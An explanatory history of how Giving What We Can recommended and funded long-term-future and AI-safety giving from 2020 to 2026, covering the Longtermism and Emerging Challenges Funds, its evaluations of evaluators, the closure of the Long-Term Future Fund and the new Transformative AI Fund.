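Under Freeman, GWWC updated its giving recommendations in the autumn of 2020. Its *November 2020 Newsletter* had separate news sections on animal welfare, global health and the long-term future. In its *December 2020 Newsletter*, GWWC advised many donors to use pooled funds. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* reported in about early 2022 that GWWC now used evaluations from Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge as well as GiveWell. Founders Pledge began by asking entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to charity, and it also researches where to give.

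According to the same report, members had given $9.7 million to the global health fund on the Effective Altruism Funds site, $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation and $4.8 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty. These three sums make up less than a tenth of the more than $250 million that members had given in all. The report gives no comparable totals for animal or long-term charities.

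By December 2021 GWWC was recommending specific organisations that worked on AI. In GWWC's *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, the researcher Michael Townsend called the subject a high-priority cause and suggested giving to two organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence worked on the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The Centre for the Governance of AI studied how to make sure that companies build powerful AI safely and that everyone benefits from it.

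Townsend argued that AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that it carried some risk of ending humanity, and that too few people were working to prevent this. Spending on the problem had grown from under $2 million in 2014 to roughly $40 million in 2019. That was still little for a risk of this size, but Townsend acknowledged that the growth had left a smaller funding gap than in GWWC's other priority causes. It was also too early to tell whether the problems could be solved, and global health had "more certain and tested solutions".

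Townsend (2021), in *Research notes for “Beneficial artificial intelligence”*, was most uncertain about the recommendations themselves. It was unclear whether either organisation lacked money rather than people with the right skills, and so whether more donations would reduce the risk. GWWC had asked the same question of Deworm the World in 2015, when GiveWell could estimate the charity's funding gap in dollars. Townsend had no such estimate for the two AI organisations and thought someone should investigate.

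## Funds for the long-term future and AI risk, 2022 to 2026

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In 2022 GWWC expected the idea to become much better known, partly because MacAskill was about to publish a book about it. GWWC wanted to give new supporters an easy way to act on the idea, so on 11 August it announced the Longtermism Fund with Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and investigates possible grants.

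GWWC already recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the pooled funds CEA had set up in 2017. That fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, and people outside the field could find the case for these grants hard to follow. The Longtermism Fund would instead support larger organisations whose work was easier to explain. GWWC proposed the fund, promoted it and wrote its reports, while Longview chose the grants. GWWC hoped that, in the best case, the fund would grow as GiveWell had, to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

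One reader of the announcement suspected that the best projects might be the ones that are hard to explain. Another replied that this mattered less because a skilled grantmaker could pass such a project on to another funder. That only helps if the other funder has time to look at it, and a year later GWWC found that the Long-Term Future Fund, the obvious funder to pass it to, was struggling to keep up with its applications.

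The new fund's first report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), came out that December. In a few months 295 donors had given just over $175,000, an average of about $600 each, and Longview divided it among four organisations:

| Recipient | Work | Grant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | Making AI systems act on human values | $70,000 | 40% |
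| SecureBio | Preventing the worst pandemics | $60,000 | 34% |
| Rethink Priorities | Research on how to improve the long-term future | $30,000 | 17% |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear weapons policy | $15,000 | 9% |

AI received the largest grant but less than half of the money. The fund spread its grants across causes because even expert grantmakers were unsure which risk an extra dollar would reduce most. It was prepared to stop spreading them if one cause proved consistently better value.

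The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence was one of two AI organisations that Townsend had suggested in 2021, while doubting that it was short of money. Longview wrote that it made the grant because the centre had a strong record of training researchers and would spend the money on graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure. Its published reasons did not include any assessment of whether the centre could have found the $70,000 elsewhere.

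### Evaluating the evaluators

GWWC stopped doing its own charity research in 2016 and relied on outside evaluators. Until 2023 it chose them by their reputation and by whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors. By then more than a dozen organisations were evaluating charities or making grants to do the most good, and some of them disagreed about where to give within the same cause. GWWC pointed out that nobody was independently checking their work. In late 2023 its researchers examined six of them, two in each of three areas: global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

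They began with a general list of questions, such as whose welfare an evaluator considers and whether it is really looking for the best opportunities. After reading what the evaluator sent them, they picked out the questions that would settle the decision. For a fund that supports animal charities, one question was whether its grading system tracked how much good an extra dollar would do. They showed the evaluator these questions, asked for comments, and investigated until they could justify a decision. They did not compare the three areas, leaving donors to choose between them.

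GWWC originally planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet this standard, taken literally. GWWC explained that it had meant a weaker standard, roughly that no other option it had evaluated was clearly better. This test is easier to pass when GWWC has evaluated fewer options, and it had evaluated two for catastrophic risks.

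The work was also quick. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports an average of about ten working days per organisation, including planning and correspondence. GWWC kept GiveWell as its adviser on global health and dropped several charities it had recommended on the advice of evaluators it hadn't yet examined. For catastrophic risks, it now recommended only funds, and no individual AI organisations.

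### Judging a fund GWWC had started

One of the six evaluations covered the Longtermism Fund, which put GWWC in an awkward position. GWWC had come up with the fund, asked Longview to run it and written its publicity. Townsend, the evaluation's main author, had answered readers' questions about the fund when it launched. GWWC and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

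GWWC withdrew from the fund partway through the evaluation. Longview took full ownership and responsibility for the reports, and the fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. GWWC told past donors about the changes on 28 November 2023.

The withdrawal reduced the conflict of interest, but GWWC still had a stake in finding that its idea was good. Townsend (2023) disclosed the conflict at the start of *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*. Townsend also counted it in the fund's favour that its goals closely matched those of a new fund GWWC was launching, although they were bound to match because GWWC had shaped both.

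The tie through Effective Ventures was also ending. EV UK (2024), the British charity of Effective Ventures, reported that its trustees had decided in November 2023 to make all its projects independent. GWWC now consists of separate British and American charities.

The case for the fund rested mainly on how Longview made decisions. Townsend had partial access to the reasoning behind the fund's grants and looked at six grants or investigations from Longview's wider work. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made further funding depend on the first year's results. Townsend found no gaps in the reasoning but lacked the expertise to check most of its premises.

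Townsend could check the results of an older grant, which Longview had made outside the fund. Public information showed that the recipient had done at least as well as Longview had forecast. This is better evidence than an orderly process, but it concerns a single grant. Townsend saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded, so it was hard to tell how selective Longview was.

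Longview's wider work mattered because someone else would have paid for many of the projects the fund supported. A donation to the fund might then only free up money for Longview's major donors or Open Philanthropy to spend elsewhere. GWWC had accepted a similar argument about Open Philanthropy in 2017. This time its researchers did look for signs that Longview coordinated well with other funders. They found plenty of indirect evidence but did not check detailed examples.

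The evaluation also found that GWWC had left the case against a grant out of the public reports it wrote, even though Longview's internal documents nearly always considered it. That is a serious omission for a fund meant to explain its choices to ordinary donors.

Other limits came from the field itself. Experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, and they have few ways to find out who is right, since success means that a disaster doesn't happen. Much of the work is also too new to have a track record.

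### The Long-Term Future Fund and an even split

GWWC evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in the same round, more than six years after first recommending it. The researchers found that the fund attracted high-quality applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them and could put a lot more money to use. But they also found that its managers needed to record better and fuller reasons for their grants and to answer applicants faster. GWWC mainly blamed both problems on a large rise in applications, which the fund did not have enough staff to handle.

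GWWC thought Longview's process needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but did not conclude that Longview's grants did more good. The Long-Term Future Fund gave a larger share of its grants to AI work, and its money was more likely to reach projects that nobody else would fund. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund made fewer, larger grants and spent more time on each. Townsend had suggested in 2022 that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants might be better value, but dropped that view after studying both funds. GWWC recommended the two equally because it found no good reason to prefer either.

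In November 2023 GWWC launched its own Risks and Resilience Fund for donors who didn't want to choose between funds. It normally passes on their donations every quarter, and GWWC decided to split them equally between the two recommended funds. The first payments came from donations of £15,807 and $111,248 received in the last quarter of 2023.

From October 2024 to July 2026, Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* paid the same amounts, to the cent, to Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Each received $619,456, £174,895 and €61,088. The payments were not always equal at the time. In July 2025, for example, Longview's fund received $325,156 and the Long-Term Future Fund received nothing, because EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, was merging with CEA. GWWC made up the missing amounts in December.

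GWWC was slower to revisit the judgement behind the split. Townsend had planned to evaluate a third option, Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, in 2024, but GWWC had still not evaluated it in 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* shows that the 2025 round informed only the global health recommendations. GWWC had meanwhile removed The Humane League, an animal charity, from its list because it was not confident in recommending the charity for another year without a new evaluation. It allowed funds to go longer between evaluations because it thought grantmaking changes more slowly than a charity's programmes.

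### Both recommended funds close

In 2026 the managers of both funds decided to close them. The Long-Term Future Fund's team announced its decision on 11 August. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Its managers thought their other work would do more good. Few others made grants for AI safety when the fund began, but several now made many. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, created legal risks for CEA, and Parikh had begun to avoid proposals that would be difficult for it.

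Parikh thought handing the fund to a new team would mislead donors, because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The managers decided to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several funders choose which evaluators' rankings to follow. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, had started Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The rest would go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

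Longview closed the Emerging Challenges Fund because running a public fund across several causes took a lot of time, and because it thought it was better suited to advising major donors. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 donors had contributed since 2022 and the fund had granted over $3.5 million, with one last round still to come. GiveWell, which GWWC had in mind as a model at the launch, moves many times that amount in a year. Longview still offers private funds on AI and nuclear weapons to people giving more than $100,000, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. It sends reports on these funds directly to donors, which lets it support riskier or confidential projects.

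The closures left GWWC with no vetted alternative in AI safety, where it had vetted only two funds. This was an unusual way for its recommendations to fail, because nobody had found that the funds were doing poor work. One stated reason for the closures was that AI safety now attracted far more money.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the successor on the day the old fund's closure became public. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million from the old fund. Its grants will typically be between $10,000 and $150,000, mostly for technical AI safety and AI governance. A small minority may fund work on questions such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. The fund will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI.

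Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, argued that a great deal of money was about to arrive and too few organisations were able to use it. Lundin cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. New organisations often start with a small grant, which large funders find inefficient to make. If a first $25,000 is easier to get, more people may try to start one. Lundin expected most of the resulting projects to achieve little, but a few to do enough good to justify funding them all.

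Parikh and Lundin disagree about who should make such grants. Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep judgement about AI safety, and the old fund relied on people who spent most of their time working in the field. Lundin favours full-time staff, and points to the Animal Welfare Fund, which raised much more money after its head went full-time. Full-time staff should at least help with slow replies, one of GWWC's two complaints in 2023, but it is harder to predict whether they will choose better projects.

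GWWC lets people donate to the new fund through its website but does not recommend it. It has decided that its 2023 verdict on the old fund doesn't apply to the new one, because the managers and remit are different. In *Transformative AI Fund*, GWWC treats the $1 million as a positive signal, since the old managers could have granted the money themselves. The signal is fairly weak, because Parikh is advising the new fund and the old managers had a reason to help it get started whatever they thought of its prospects.

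### What GWWC did next

GWWC approached eight possible evaluators in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready to be evaluated. GWWC hoped to have a result by December. Before 2023, the fund would have qualified for a recommendation just because Longview ran it, according to GWWC's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. GWWC plans to evaluate several more funds in early 2027, including the Transformative AI Fund.

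The date of a gift to the Risks and Resilience Fund now determines what happens to it. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* sets out the arrangement:

- Money received before October 2026 still goes to the two closing funds, for their last grants.
- If the nuclear fund passes its evaluation, it will probably get a share of the money received from October onwards, but not all of it.
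- GWWC will hold the remainder until it finishes the early 2027 evaluations.

Some money that donors gave through GWWC may already have gone to a fund GWWC has not vetted. The Long-Term Future Fund received payments from the Risks and Resilience Fund as late as July 2026, and a few weeks later its managers promised about a quarter of its balance to the Transformative AI Fund. Individual donations can't be traced, but the two decisions are hard to reconcile.

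Waiting also has a drawback, because a gift made in October could sit unused for several months. Lundin cites Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately for building new organisations. GWWC thinks a better-informed decision is worth the delay, but lists three unevaluated funds for donors who disagree. If none of the 2027 candidates is good enough, its researchers expect to choose projects themselves, with advice from experts. GWWC gave up this kind of work in 2016, and its researchers admitted in 2023 that they lacked deep expertise in this area.

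### Recommendations and giving in December 2026

Giving What We Can had ten recommendations in April 2026 and nine in mid-August. Its *Best Charities* listed eight by 5 December, and none was an outside fund for catastrophic risks.

| Cause area | What GWWC recommends |
|---|---|
| Global health and wellbeing | Against Malaria Foundation; Malaria Consortium; Helen Keller Intl, for vitamin A; New Incentives, for vaccination; two funds run by GiveWell |
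| Animal welfare | EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund; Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants |
| Global catastrophic risks, including AI | No outside charity or fund; only GWWC's own Risks and Resilience Fund |

GWWC decided against Movement Grants in 2023 but added it later. GWWC still calls the Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for donors who want to follow the latest research on catastrophic risks, even though it can't yet tell them where most new donations will go.

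In mid-August, Giving What We Can's *Donation platform* offered donors 12 programmes on catastrophic risks, 17 on global health and 10 on animals, in addition to the recommended ones. To be included, a programme has to work on a serious problem and appear, from public information, to have a reasonable approach.

GWWC renamed its main pledge the 10% Pledge in 2024. Many donors give to programmes GWWC doesn't recommend. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimated that half of the money people gave under GWWC's pledges in those two years went to programmes it recommended. The share was 73 percent for money people gave through GWWC without a pledge.

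The breakdown by cause is less certain. Whitfield sorted the largest recipients and a sample of the smaller ones by cause, but left out some of the biggest donors. Including one of them, who had given $10 million to a climate fund, would have changed the breakdown greatly.

The Risks and Resilience Fund, Giving What We Can's default option for catastrophic risks, paid out about $1.3 million in 2025 at that year's exchange rates. GWWC's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the donations people record with GWWC at over $80 million a year. By this rough measure, the fund accounted for less than 2 percent of recorded donations. The full share for these risks was larger, because people could also give directly to AI organisations or to other funds.
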